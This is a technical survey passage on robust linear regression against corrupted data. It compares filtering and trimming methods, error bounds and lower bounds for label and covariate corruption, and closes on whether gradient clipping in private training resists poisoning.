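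The experiments used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of w. One dataset was synthetic, with 5,000 training points and 500 Gaussian covariates. The other came from drug discovery and had 3,084 training points and 410 covariates. The attack tries to make the fitted parameter zero. It gives all the false points nearly the same covariate, a multiple of the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the honest data, and the same label, with the opposite sign to the multiple. Their gradients then cancel the honest ones at w = 0. Tuning the sizes of the covariate and the label separately, and adding a little noise, hides the points from simpler defences.

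The competing methods removed the points with the most distant covariates, the largest losses or the largest gradients, or used RANSAC, which fits many random subsets and keeps the best result. Sever did substantially better than these methods once corrupted points made up about 1.5% of the synthetic data or 5.5% of the drug data. Most of them did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly discarded uncorrupted points. The mean squared test errors on the drug data with 10% corruption were as follows.

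| Training data and defence | Test error |
|---|---|
| No added corruption | 1.23 |
| 10% corruption, Sever | 1.42 |
| 10% corruption, competing methods | 1.51 to 2.33 |

Sever's excess error was thus about two thirds of the best competitor's. Sever remained fairly accurate even when the attack was tuned against it. These runs used a simplified filter that removed the highest-scoring points in each of four rounds. The share of points removed per round was fixed and based on the true corrupted fraction, which an analyst would rarely know. The theorem covers the filter with the random cutoff, not this simplified version.

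Repeated rounds matter because some false points can keep Sever from detecting others. In a related test on spam classification with 3% corruption, some false points were correctly classified after the first fit, so they had zero gradients and Sever could detect them only after removing others. With two rounds, the worst attack caused an error of 13.5%. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused trouble.

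### Samples, speed and unknown covariance

The error bounds for Sever and robust gradient descent are of order σ√ε because they assume little about the tails. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) assumes Gaussian covariates and noise and reaches σε log(1/ε), which nearly matches the lower bound of order σε. When the covariance is the identity, its method needs only about d/ε² samples.

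When Σ is the identity, the average of yx equals w*, so a robust estimate of this average also estimates w*. Computing it is equivalent to taking one step of robust gradient descent from w = 0 with η = 1. The error is proportional to √(σ² + ‖w*‖²), so the estimate is poor when ‖w*‖ is large. Subtracting the fitted values from the labels and repeating the procedure reduces the error each time, as further gradient steps do.

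Reusing one dataset for all these steps is a problem because it makes w depend on the data. If w − w* has length 1 and points along one honest covariate of length √d, that point has a residual of about √d and a gradient of length about d. It alone adds about d²/n to the variance, so bounding the variance for every w would take about d² samples. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart avoid this by setting aside points with large residuals in each round. They return these points afterward because the group may contain more honest points than false ones.

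If the covariance is unknown, some methods first estimate it robustly and use the estimate to rescale the covariates so that every direction has about the same variance. This removes the dependence on κ but requires about d²/ε² more covariates, which need no labels. Faster methods skip the rescaling and still depend on κ. Adil and colleagues compare these methods and add a new result for Gaussian covariates. In the table, n is the number of samples, and the entries omit constants and most logarithmic factors.

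| Method | Error | Samples | Running example | Running time | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, identity covariance | σε log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 10⁸ | Polynomial | Small constant |
| The same, unknown covariance | σε log(1/ε) | d²/ε² | 10¹² | Polynomial | Small constant |
| Robust gradient descent, 2020 version | σκ√ε | d/ε | 10⁶ | ndκ/ε⁶ | 1/κ² |
| Alternating fits and filters, 2021 analysis | σ√(εκ) | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | 10¹⁴ | nd√κ/ε | 1/κ |
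| The same algorithm, Adil and colleagues | σ√(εκ) | d/ε⁴ | 10¹² | nd√κ/ε | 1/κ |

The condition number κ has a large effect on the error bound. With κ = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound σκ√ε equals σ, at the edge of what the theorem allows, while σ√(εκ) is 0.32σ. The smaller bound comes from measuring progress in the covariance-weighted error, which gives little weight to the low-variance directions where the gradient is short.

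Adil and colleagues kept the 2021 algorithm but improved the proof that, for every direction u of w − w*, nearly all the honest points have gradients with bounded variance. In the earlier proof, the failure probability for each u was about exp(−n/d). Covering all directions takes about exp(d) choices of u, so n had to be of order d². For Gaussian covariates, the components of x along u and at right angles to u can be treated as independent. Once points with very large components are left out, the failure probability drops to roughly exp(−n), and n of order d is enough.

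The new result uses d/ε⁴ samples, and the slower method, which estimates the covariance, uses d²/ε². The new result therefore needs fewer samples only when d exceeds 1/ε². In the running example both sample sizes equal 10¹², so the slower method needs no more data, and its error is smaller. With 10% corruption, the new bound would be 10⁸ samples, compared with 10¹⁰ for the slower method.

Estimating the covariance also now takes fewer samples when ε is small. Adil and colleagues cite a 2025 estimator that needs close to ε²d² + d samples, with slightly larger exponents. For ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, ε²d² equals d. Below about ε²d² samples, they know of no efficient algorithm that provably beats the trivial estimate w = 0 when εκ is large.

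## Can the covariates be cleaned once, before the regression?

In the eight-point dataset where trimming stopped at a slope of −0.91, the corrupted covariates were 10 and 20, and the clean ones were at most 4. An analyst who dropped the two largest covariates before fitting would have kept six clean points and found a slope of exactly 1. Pensia and colleagues extend this idea to high dimensions. They filter the covariates without using the labels, then run Huber, median or trimmed least-squares regression on the remaining points.

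### One filter, no labels

As with gradients, the filter finds a direction of excess variance and randomly discards the points that cause it. Covariates are easier to filter because the uncorrupted ones have mean zero, which the analyst need not estimate, and variance 1 in every direction. That variance stays the same however far w is from w*, so the threshold depends on neither e nor σ.

In the running example, the aligned attack raises the variance along v to about 101. Each false point scores 10,000, while honest points average 1, so the first random cutoff removes all the false points and almost no honest ones. To get past a filter that stops at an average score of 3, the attacker must move the cluster from 100v to about 14v. The regression must then tolerate the false points that remain.

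### Why the label-only proofs work again

The proofs for label corruption assume uncorrupted covariates mainly to ensure that no small group of points contributes much along any direction. Filtering restores this property even if some corrupted points remain.

Suppose the surviving covariates are stable with parameters ε and δ. The average of (x·v)² is at most 1 + δ²/ε over all of them and at least 1 − δ²/ε over any 1 − ε share of them. Subtracting one total from the other shows that any group of at most εn surviving covariates, corrupted or not, adds at most 3δ²/ε to the average of (x·v)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the group adds at most 2δ to the average of |x·v|.

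If the regression caps residuals at θ, the surviving false points can therefore shift the average gradient by at most 2θδ. For Gaussian covariates, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε), which gives the same bound as under label corruption, up to a constant. The inequality for (x·v)² also gives the condition under which Bhatia and colleagues proved that trimming converges, and the inequality for |x·v| gives the corresponding condition for median regression.

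A rough calculation for the running example uses the same assumptions as the one for filtered gradients. The filter stops at a variance of 3 and mistakenly discards at most 1% of the points, on top of the 1% that the attacker deleted. The surviving false points can push with a force of at most √(0.01 × 3) θ, or 0.17θ, and the missing honest points add at most another 0.05θ. Huber regression with θ = 1.345σ would have an error of at most about 0.39σ, and median regression about 0.30σ. Without the filter, the attacker could make both errors arbitrarily large. The earlier calculation, for filtering the gradient at every step, gave 0.36σ.

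### Guarantees

Pensia and colleagues assume that the uncorrupted covariates have mean zero, identity covariance and bounded fourth moments in every direction. Most of their results also require the noise to be independent of the covariates. The attacker may replace any εn of the n data points, where ε is below a small constant. Before filtering for Huber regression, the algorithm pairs the data points and subtracts one from the other in each pair to make the noise symmetric. This halves the sample and can double the corrupted fraction.

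The table shows the part of the error that remains however large the sample is, without constants.

| Regression after filtering | Assumptions | Error | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | Bounded fourth moments of covariates | σε^(3/4) | 0.032σ |
| Huber | Gaussian covariates | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.021σ |
| Huber | Covariance unknown, variances between ½ and 2 | σ√ε | 0.1σ |
| Trimming | Bounded fourth moments of covariates and noise | σε^(1/4) | 0.32σ |
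| Median | Noise of finite average size, possibly dependent on x | Order of the average noise size | Does not shrink with ε |

These results need a sample of order d log d and do not include sampling error. The second row is smaller than the 0.39σ calculated above partly because the theorem omits constants. Its proof also attributes only the variance above 1 to the false points, whereas the rough calculation attributed all the variance to them.

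Median regression has the weakest guarantee but needs no tuning, so Pensia and colleagues suggest using it to set the Huber threshold. When there is no attacker, they fit the median regression to half the sample and set the threshold to a high quantile of the residuals in the other half. An attacker who sees all the data can make the two halves depend on each other, which complicates the proof.

Awasthi and colleagues later proved that, with Gaussian noise and sub-Gaussian covariates, filtering followed by trimming has an error of order σε log(1/ε), the same as trimming alone under label corruption. This improves on the earlier analysis, which implies only a bound of order σ√ε.

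Their trimmed likelihood estimator, run after the filter, also covers generalised linear models, in which the distribution of the label depends on x·w. In Poisson regression, for instance, the label is a count with mean exp(x·w). The error bounds are the same as for label corruption. For Poisson regression the bound is of order ε exp(√log(1/ε)), and for binomial regression, where the label counts successes in m trials, it is of order

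ε√(log(m/ε) log(1/ε)/m).

At ε = 0.01, these expressions are 0.085 for Poisson regression and 0.0065 for binomial regression with m = 100. Earlier methods based on robust gradients had errors of order √ε, which is 0.1 at this corruption rate, so the advantage for Poisson regression is small. At ε = 0.0001 the advantage is larger, because the Poisson expression is 0.002 and √ε is 0.01. The earlier methods allowed heavier tails, but they required bounds on the label variance that Poisson and binomial regression do not satisfy.

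### Simulations

Pensia and colleagues tested the filter on 200 points with 40 covariates and repeated the experiment 50,000 times. Both the covariates and the noise had heavy tails, and w* had length 1. The attack set 20 labels to 200, and for ten of those points it also set every covariate to 10. The other ten points kept their original covariates, which made the test harder, since otherwise a filter that removed every point with corrupted covariates would also have removed every corrupted label. The filter discarded 30 points.

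The error of least squares ranged from 18 to 150. Trimming without the filter had errors of up to 16, although every run started within 2 of w*. Filtering significantly improved both trimming and Huber regression. But the false covariates had length 63 and a typical honest one had length about 4, so a simple length check would have found them, as in the simulations of Prasad and colleagues.

A second experiment had no attacker and even heavier tails. Discarding ten of the 200 points made both methods more accurate, and Huber regression did better than trimming. The largest error of least squares was about 37.

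### Once, or at every step?

Filtering the covariates takes less computation than filtering the gradients because it happens only once. It also simplifies the proof, because covariates, unlike gradients, do not change during the descent.

The main drawback is that the analyst must know the covariance of the honest covariates. If they had a standard deviation of 10 along v, their variance there would be 100, nearly the same as under the aligned attack, and a filter set for a variance of 1 would discard honest points. An analyst who knows the covariance can rescale the covariates so that every direction has variance 1. Awasthi and colleagues need to know it only when the attacker can corrupt covariates, because otherwise the analyst can estimate it from the covariates themselves.

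Filtering gradients requires less prior knowledge of the covariance than filtering covariates. Robust gradient descent works with unequal variances as long as ε is below about 1/κ², although its error grows with κ. When the covariance is unknown, the guarantee for filtering covariates holds only if the variances are within a constant factor of each other, and even then the error rises to σ√ε.

The two methods can also work together. Pensia and colleagues start from an estimate ŵ with an error of order σ, such as median regression on the filtered points, and compute a robust mean of the vectors

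ŵ + x(y − x·ŵ).

This is one step of robust gradient descent with η = 1, and it reduces the error to order σ√ε. When the covariates and the noise are both sub-Gaussian, a second step reduces it to σε log(1/ε). The analyst then filters gradients only twice, but still needs to know the covariance.

### When a feature is rare

All these guarantees assume that no small group of uncorrupted points holds most of the information about a weight. Chen and colleagues' example, which has a single covariate equal to 0 or 1, violates this assumption. If the covariate is 1 for only 1% of the points, deleting those points removes all its variation, and no filter can restore it. Rescaled to unit variance, such a covariate has a fourth moment of about 100. A bound on the fourth moment therefore limits how rarely such a covariate can be 1, and the tolerated ε depends on that bound.

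Let p be the share of points with x = 1, and suppose again that there is no noise and that w* is either R or −R. The analyst can only compare the numbers of positive and negative labels at x = 1. The table shows how large p must be for most of those labels to have the same sign as w* when ε = 0.01.

| What the attacker changes | Honest share at x = 1 | Largest false share at x = 1 | Sign recoverable when |
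|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, at random points | 0.99p | 0.01p | p is above 0 |
| Labels, at chosen points | p − 0.01 | 0.01 | p is above 2% |
| Covariates and labels, at random points | 0.99p | 0.01 | p is above 1.01% |
| Covariates and labels, at chosen points | p − 0.01 | 0.01 | p is above 2% |

In this example, an attacker who can choose which points to corrupt does as much damage with false labels alone as with full replacement, so the ability to change covariates matters only when the attacker cannot choose the points.

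If the sign cannot be recovered, any estimate is off by at least R in one of the two cases. Chen and colleagues state this as a mean squared prediction error of at least order εR². For p = ε = 0.01, the square root of that error is 0.1R, even though the honest labels contain no noise.

### False labels at random points

For label corruption at random points, Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee with no assumption about how the covariates are distributed. The covariates can be any fixed vectors of length at most 1, so a feature may be as rare as it likes. Each label is false with probability ε, which can be anything up to 0.499, and the attacker may choose the false labels after seeing everything else. The noise is sub-Gaussian and w* has length at most R. As n grows, the root-mean-square error of the predictions at the observed covariates falls to order

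σε√log(1/ε),

or 0.021σ at 1% corruption, close to the lower bound of order σε. The guarantee concerns predictions because the weight of a feature that never occurs is impossible to estimate, and has no effect on them.

The other terms in the bound vanish slowly. One of them is ε^(1/4) R (log min(n, d)/n)^(1/4), which is about 0.0055R for the sizes in the running example. If R is 100σ, this term alone is 0.55σ, far more than the limiting error.

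The algorithm alternates between a least-squares fit and a convex program that reweights the points. The program constrains how the reweighting changes the spread of the covariates. Random corruption leaves about 99% of the spread intact along any well-represented direction, so weights that eliminate such a direction cannot be right. Ordinary trimming lacks this constraint and may discard every point that contains a rare feature.

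Huber and median regression cannot match this guarantee. Chen and colleagues construct a covariate distribution for which minimising any convex loss of the residuals leaves a mean squared error of at least order ε³Rσ. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this lower bound exceeds the square of their method's limiting error once R is above about 460σ. The distribution is far from Gaussian, so the guarantees for Huber regression with Gaussian covariates still hold.

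A version of the algorithm also works when an adversary chooses each new covariate after seeing all the earlier predictions. The average squared error still approaches order σ²ε² log(1/ε), as long as the honest labels follow the linear model at whatever covariates the adversary picks. Pensia and colleagues similarly observe that, with filtering, the error bound does not depend on ε if an attacker replaces 1% of the covariates without knowing the noise and the labels then follow the linear model at the new covariates. Unusual covariates are harmless in these settings when their labels are honest.

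### When every row has a few bad entries

So far, we have treated each corrupted data point as corrupted as a whole. But if each covariate comes from a different sensor, a fault may corrupt one entry of a record and leave the others intact. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who may change up to a fraction γ of the entries in each column and may choose different rows for different columns.

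Discarding whole rows soon becomes impossible as the number of covariates grows. If γ = 1% and entries are corrupted independently, a row with 10,000 covariates has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of containing no corrupted entries. An attacker who spreads the corruption evenly needs only γ = 0.01% to corrupt one entry in every such row.

Diakonikolas and colleagues compare three estimators for standard Gaussian covariates. The first treats every row with a bad entry as corrupted and runs a standard robust regression with ε = γd. The second uses the fact that the average of y times the j-th covariate equals the j-th weight, and estimates each of these averages separately with a trimmed mean or a median. The third returns zero. The table gives their errors for d = 10,000, omitting constant factors.

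| Share γ of bad entries per column | Length of w* | By rows: γdσ | By columns: γ√d √(‖w*‖² + σ²) | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10σ | 0.1σ | 0.01σ | 10σ |
| 0.001% | 1,000σ | 0.1σ | 1σ | 1,000σ |
| 0.1% | 10σ | No guarantee | 1σ | 10σ |
| 1% | 10σ | No guarantee | 10σ | 10σ |

Working by rows is best only if bad entries are very rare and w* is longer than about √d σ, which is 100σ here. Estimating each column separately is a poor choice against corrupted rows but often the best one against corrupted entries. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that over almost the whole range of γ, σ and ‖w*‖, no method can improve on the best of the three by more than a constant factor. Once γ exceeds 4/√d, or 4% in the running example, no method does substantially better than returning zero.

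The error of the column-by-column estimate grows with the norm of w*. When whole rows are corrupted, an analyst can remove this dependence by subtracting the fitted values x·ŵ from the labels and repeating the estimate. But when individual entries are corrupted in each column, one bad entry in x also corrupts x·ŵ, so a single subtraction can raise the share of bad labels from γ to γd.

The lower bounds hold even if the attacker changes no labels. Suppose all 10,000 weights are equal and w* has length σ. Each covariate then has a correlation of only 0.007 with the label, so changing a few entries can reverse it. With the construction in the proof, an attacker can make data from w* look exactly like data from −w* by changing about 0.45% of the entries in each column. Any estimate then has an error of at least σ in one of the two cases.

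Knowing which entries are corrupted does not help in general. The lower bounds also apply to an attacker who only deletes entries and leaves visible gaps, because choosing which entries to delete can hide the difference between w* and −w* just as well.

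## Is label corruption easier in principle, or only for known algorithms?

Label corruption could be easier than covariate corruption in three senses: the smallest error that any method can guarantee might be lower, simpler algorithms might reach it, or the guarantees might need weaker assumptions. The evidence so far is mostly about known algorithms, where capping the residual is enough to handle false labels but false covariates need a filter. This evidence doesn't show how small the error can be in principle, because an undiscovered method might do better. Showing that requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no method can achieve a smaller error, however much data and computing time it has.

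### Two parameters that produce the same data

The standard proof finds two different true parameters whose data an attacker can make identical. Liu and colleagues do this with a single standard normal covariate x. If w* = 0, the label y is standard normal and independent of x. If w* = α, the label is αx + z, where the noise z has variance 1 − α², so y is again standard normal. The two cases differ only in a slight correlation between x and y. For α = 0.01, their joint distributions overlap in all but about 0.3% of their probability. An attacker who rewrites about 0.3% of the labels can therefore make data with w* = 0 indistinguishable from data with w* = 0.01.

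An attacker with a budget of 1% can hide a larger difference. Suppose the true parameter is either b or −b, and in both cases the attacker changes just enough labels to reach the average of the two distributions. For small b this takes a fraction b/(πσ) of the labels, so 1% is enough for b = 0.031σ. Any estimate misses by at least 0.031σ in at least one of the two cases. More data doesn't help, because both cases produce the same distribution. With d covariates, the attacker can use the same construction along a single direction, so the lower bound of πσε for a budget of ε does not depend on d.

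This is the lower bound of order σε that earlier sections used as a benchmark. Median regression comes close to it, with an error of at most about 0.036σ against the same attacker.

### How much do false covariates add?

Under Huber contamination the attacker can also invent covariates. Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, proved that the optimal error is still of order σε, plus the usual sampling error σ√(d/n). The lower bound again comes from pairs of parameters whose data the attacker can make identical. The estimator that attains the optimal error maximises regression depth, a measure that Rousseeuw and Hubert introduced.

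The depth of a candidate w is the smallest share, over all directions v, of points for which v·x and y − x·w have the same sign. At w = w* the honest residuals are pure noise, so this share is one half in every direction. At any other w, it falls below one half in some directions. The estimator picks the w with the greatest depth.

Unlike the median regression objective, depth depends only on counts of points, so a false point has the same weight whether its covariate has length 1 or one million. An attacker who replaces 1% of a very large sample can lower the depth of w* by at most one percentage point and raise that of a wrong parameter by at most one. The wrong parameter can become deeper than w* only if its depth on clean data is within two percentage points of one half. For Gaussian data, an error of length e lowers the depth by about e/(πσ), so the estimate is within about 0.063σ of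 w* in any dimension.

A label attacker who picks the points can force an error of 0.031σ, so the power to falsify covariates as well gains at most a factor of about two. Against this label attacker, clean covariates do not improve the optimal rate. They do make that rate much easier to reach, since maximising depth means searching over all directions for every candidate w, which is infeasible when d is large. (When the covariance is known, robust mean estimation comes within a logarithmic factor of the same error efficiently.)

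### When every label is equally at risk

The attacker has to concentrate on large covariates to hide the difference between 0.031σ and −0.031σ, because the labels predicted by the two parameters are further apart there. It must falsify about 1.3% of the labels at |x| = 1 and 3.8% at |x| = 3, but almost none near x = 0.

Some attackers cannot choose their targets in this way. On the film site, a fraudster might offer bribes that one account holder in a hundred accepts, regardless of which films that person has rated. The fraudster can then dictate scores that depend on the person's record. In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026), Diakonikolas and colleagues study this attacker, who falsifies each label with probability ε whatever its covariate, but may choose the false value with the covariate in view. For standard Gaussian covariates, they prove that the optimal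 error is of order

σ√(d/n) + σε/√log(3 + nε²/d).

As n grows, both terms tend to zero even if ε stays fixed at, say, 10%, which makes the estimate consistent. Under Huber contamination no estimate is consistent at any fixed ε, so clean covariates do lower the best possible error here.

The advantage comes from large covariates. If 1% of the labels at a given x are false, the median label there shifts by at most about 0.013σ. That shift changes the estimated slope by 0.013σ at x = 1 but by only 0.003σ at x = 4. With one covariate, the optimal estimator is therefore median regression on the points with |x| ≥ t, for a suitable cutoff t. The table shows the trade-off for one million points, 1% false labels and Gaussian noise.

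| Cutoff t | Points kept | Error the attacker can leave | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.0101σ | 0.0013σ |
| 1 | 317,000 | 0.0076σ | 0.0014σ |
| 2 | 45,500 | 0.0052σ | 0.0025σ |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.0038σ | 0.0073σ |
| 4 | 63 | 0.0030σ | 0.037σ |

The sum of the two errors is smallest near t = 2, where it is about 0.0077σ. With 100 times as many points, the sampling errors shrink to a tenth of their size, the best cutoff rises to about 3, and the total falls to 0.0046σ.

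Keeping only the points with long covariates fails in high dimensions, because Gaussian covariates all have nearly the same length. For d = 10,000, a length cutoff of 98 keeps almost every point, while a cutoff of 102 discards more than 99% of them and leaves points that are only about 2% longer than average. The remaining points' components along the direction of the error are still of size about 1.

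Diakonikolas and colleagues instead build the cutoff into regression depth. For each direction v, they count only the points with |v·x| ≥ t. A point excluded in one direction may count in another, so nearly all the data can remain in use. With t of about ½√log(nε²/d), maximising this truncated depth gives the optimal error.

The matching lower bound needs more than two candidate parameters, and its proof uses at least 2^d of them, each of length σδ, spread over all directions. If the labels they predict at a covariate x lie within about σε of one another, the attacker can choose false labels that make the resulting distributions identical. Only points with |v·x| above about ε/δ therefore give information about a candidate in direction v. The share of such points falls roughly like exp(−(ε/δ)²/2), so each further reduction in the error takes far more data than the last.

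In the running example nε²/d equals 1, and the optimal error is at least of order σε. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to a third of σε would take about 8 × 10¹¹ points, and reducing it to a tenth would take about 3 × 10⁵¹. Covariates with heavier tails would reduce the number of points needed, because extreme values are more common. For Laplace-type tails, whose density falls exponentially in |v·x|, the bound contains the logarithm instead of its square root, and reducing the error to a tenth of σε would take about 2 × 10¹² points. Under Huber contamination, the same change of tails does not affect the optimal rate.

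### Can an efficient algorithm use this advantage?

Truncated depth, like ordinary depth, is infeasible to maximise in high dimensions. Median regression is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and its error against this attacker is of order σ√(d/n) + σε. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on the σε term by more than a constant factor.

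Their main result concerns statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a bounded function of x and y, receives its average to within some tolerance, and uses the answer to choose the next function. It has no access to individual data points. An average over n points is accurate to about 1/√n, so a smaller tolerance requires more data. Gradient descent fits this description because each step needs only an average gradient. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart remarked in 2018 that all the recent algorithms for high-dimensional robust estimation fitted it too.

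Suppose that a statistical-query algorithm is to reach an error of σδ, with δ well below ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that it needs either a number of queries exponential in some power of d, or a tolerance that corresponds to at least

d^(c(ε/δ)²) samples,

where c is a constant. In principle, a sample of order (d/ε²) exp((ε/δ)²) is enough, up to a constant in the exponent. The dimension enters that expression only as a factor, whereas in the lower bound it is raised to a power that grows as the target error shrinks. An algorithm restricted to a fixed power of d samples therefore cannot push its error below a constant times σε.

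In the proof, an attacker hides v, the direction of w*. Without corruption, the covariates with label y are shifted along v by an amount proportional to y, so averaging the covariates within each label group reveals v. The attacker can cancel this shift by choosing which covariates receive which false labels. It can also make the variance and higher moments along v match those of a standard normal variable, up to an order m proportional to (ε/δ)². In every direction perpendicular to v, the covariates in each group are exactly standard normal.

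An algorithm that uses only low-order moments then detects nothing unusual. Differences first appear in moments of order above m, and with d covariates there are on the order of d^m such moments. Truncated depth avoids this obstacle by checking the tails along every direction separately, but this requires an exhaustive search.

A second result covers tests that evaluate a polynomial in all the entries of the dataset. Researchers use the polynomial's degree as a stand-in for running time. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, by the usual criterion, even polynomials whose degree is a small power of d cannot reliably distinguish the attacked data from data with w* = 0 unless the sample is at least the size given above (possibly with a different constant). They derive this from the statistical-query construction through a known connection between the two frameworks, so it adds little independent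 support.

Neither result rules out every efficient algorithm, because some are known to work in ways that can't be carried out efficiently with statistical queries. For example, Gaussian elimination can quickly learn from noiseless examples which bits of a string determine whether a hidden sum is odd or even, but learning this through statistical queries would take exponentially many of them. The bounds also assume the most damaging false labels, so an efficient algorithm might do better against a less careful attacker. Because c is unspecified, the bounds describe how the required resources grow but don't give a usable sample size for 10,000 covariates.

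### A mistaken lower bound

Earlier work had suggested that clean covariates offered no statistical advantage even when every label is equally at risk. Chinot (2019), in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems when malicious outliers*, studied methods that minimise a convex loss of bounded slope, such as Huber's. The error of these methods is at most the error on clean data plus a term proportional to the fraction of false labels, even for Cauchy noise, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no mean. Chinot also stated a lower bound under which the smallest possible error is the same whether the attacker can change both covariates and labels or only labels.

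Truncated depth has a smaller error than Chinot's lower bound allows. Diakonikolas and colleagues traced the mistake to the false points in Chinot's proof, which change the distribution of the covariates. The proof therefore applies to a restricted form of Huber contamination, in which the attacker can add covariates as long as they do not become too dense anywhere, but not to an attacker who changes only the labels.

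Chinot's broader conclusion still holds for linear regression if the corruption rate may vary with the covariate. The pair b and −b then gives a valid lower bound of order σε with clean covariates. This argument also fills a gap in the work of Dalalyan and Thompson, who had cited Gao's lower bound as evidence that Huber regression is optimal, although that bound is for an attacker who can corrupt covariates as well as labels.

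### Errors that ignore the covariates

If the label errors are independent of the covariates, consistency is possible even when almost every label is wrong. Pesme and Flammarion, in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, explain why with an exact formula. For Gaussian covariates and noise, the expected gradient of the absolute loss |y − x·w| is

(a positive number) × Σ(w − w*).

The label errors affect only the positive number. They can shorten the gradient but not change its direction from that on clean data, because their contributions cancel on average.

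Pesme and Flammarion use this to analyse stochastic gradient descent, which takes a step after each new data point. Their version averages its successive estimates, and it converges to w* for any corrupted share below 100% without needing that share or σ as an input. Small label errors weaken their bound less than large ones, because a label that is off by much less than σ still carries nearly as much information as a clean one.

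d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, proved the optimal rate for Huber regression. Let α be the share of labels whose errors are at most 1 in size, on a scale where the loss changes from quadratic to linear at 2. Once n exceeds a constant times d/α², the error is of order

(1/α)√(d/n).

If 90% of the labels are wrong, the analyst needs about 100 times as many points to get the same accuracy as with clean data. If 99% are wrong, the analyst needs about 10,000 times as many. The share of wrong labels the analyst can tolerate may approach 100% as the dataset grows, whereas the limit is one half when the attacker sees the covariates.

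For standard Gaussian covariates, d'Orsi and colleagues also give an algorithm built almost entirely from medians. To estimate the j-th weight, it divides every label by that point's j-th covariate and takes the median of these ratios. It then subtracts the fitted values from the labels and repeats the procedure on fresh data. Its running time is proportional to the number of entries in the dataset, and its error is within a factor of about √log d of optimal.

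If the label errors are independent and symmetric, Huber regression can use any fixed covariates, Gaussian or not, provided that no group of O(d/α²) points accounts for more than 81% of the sum of (v·x)² along any direction v. This condition excludes rare features but allows many distributions that the theory of corrupted covariates does not cover.

The 2026 result shows that consistency is possible for small enough ε even when false labels depend on the covariates, as long as the probability of corruption does not. This contradicts Pesme and Flammarion's description of oblivious corruption as "the only contamination model under which consistency is possible". Of the seven contamination models that Diakonikolas and colleagues compare, theirs is the strongest that allows consistency.

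### When the covariance is unknown

Not knowing the covariance Σ is also a bigger obstacle when the covariates are corrupted than when only the labels are. Median regression never uses Σ, and rescaling or mixing the covariates doesn't change its predictions, so its covariance-weighted error under label corruption is the same for every Σ. With about d/ε² points, it efficiently reaches an error close to σε.

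Regression depth has the same property, so in principle about d/ε² samples are also enough when the attacker can corrupt covariates. But Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart give evidence that efficient algorithms need far more. They prove that a statistical-query algorithm using substantially fewer than d² samples cannot guarantee an error below order σ√ε. At 1% corruption, ignoring constants, that is 0.1σ instead of 0.01σ.

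In their proof, the attacker again hides the direction of w* by matching moments within each group of points that share a label. When w* has length of order √ε, the attacker can match the first three moments in every group, and detecting a difference in the fourth takes about d² samples. The bound holds even for Huber contamination. It has the same limits as other statistical-query bounds, but the best efficient algorithms so far are consistent with it, since the method whose error is within a logarithmic factor of σε uses about d²/ε² samples.

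The table below lists the errors for Gaussian covariates and noise, without constants. Only the first row includes the sampling error σ√(d/n).

| Attacker | Optimal error | Efficiently achievable error |
|---|---|---|
| Label errors independent of the covariates | σ√(d/n)/(1 − ε) | The same |
| Each label false with probability ε, to a value that may depend on the covariate | σε/√log(nε²/d) for large n | σε |
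| False labels at points the attacker chooses | σε | σε√log(1/ε) |
| Huber contamination, known covariance | σε | σε |
| Full replacement, known covariance | σε | σε log(1/ε) |
| Full replacement, unknown covariance | σε with d/ε² samples | σε log(1/ε) with d²/ε² samples; no better than σ√ε for statistical-query algorithms with far fewer than d² |

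## Does the clipping used in private and neural-network training protect against poisoned data?

In neural-network training, clipping stops an occasional huge gradient from disrupting the descent. In private training, it limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. Neither use is usually meant to defend against false data. Both normally cap the length of the whole gradient, not just the residual. How well they protect against poisoning depends on how many records the attacker controls and whether the gradients of those records point the same way.

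### Hiding one record

A randomised algorithm M is (ε_DP, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(X) in S) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P(M(X′) in S) + δ.

Pure differential privacy requires δ = 0, while approximate differential privacy allows a small positive δ. Under either, someone who sees the trained model cannot tell with confidence whether a particular person's record was in the data.

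The usual method for private training, DP-SGD, clips each record's gradient to length at most C, averages the results and adds Gaussian noise. Replacing one of n records moves the clipped average by at most 2C/n, so noise several times that size hides the change. Without clipping, a single record could move the average any distance, and no fixed amount of noise would be enough to hide it.

A lower clipping threshold requires less privacy noise but distorts more of the gradients from clean data. Varshney, Thakurta and Jain (2022), in *(Nearly) Optimal Private Linear Regression via Adaptive Clipping*, therefore re-estimate the threshold at every step so that about 99% of the gradients fall below it. As with adaptive residual clipping, the threshold shrinks as w approaches w*, and the noise shrinks with it. This rule leaves nearly every gradient unchanged, including any from poisoned data that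 are of ordinary length.

In the running example at e = σ = 1, 99% of honest gradients are shorter than about 360. If gradients are clipped to that length and there are 100 million records, one record can move the average by at most 7 × 10⁻⁶. For one step, differential privacy with ε_DP = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁹ then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0001 in each direction. A million false records with parallel gradients shift the average by 3.6, nearly 40,000 times the standard deviation of the noise.

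The definition itself shows how fast the guarantee weakens. To get from a clean dataset to one with k poisoned records, change one record at a time and apply the inequality k times. The factor e^(ε_DP) becomes e^(kε_DP), and δ grows to

δ (1 + e^(ε_DP) + … + e^((k−1)ε_DP)).

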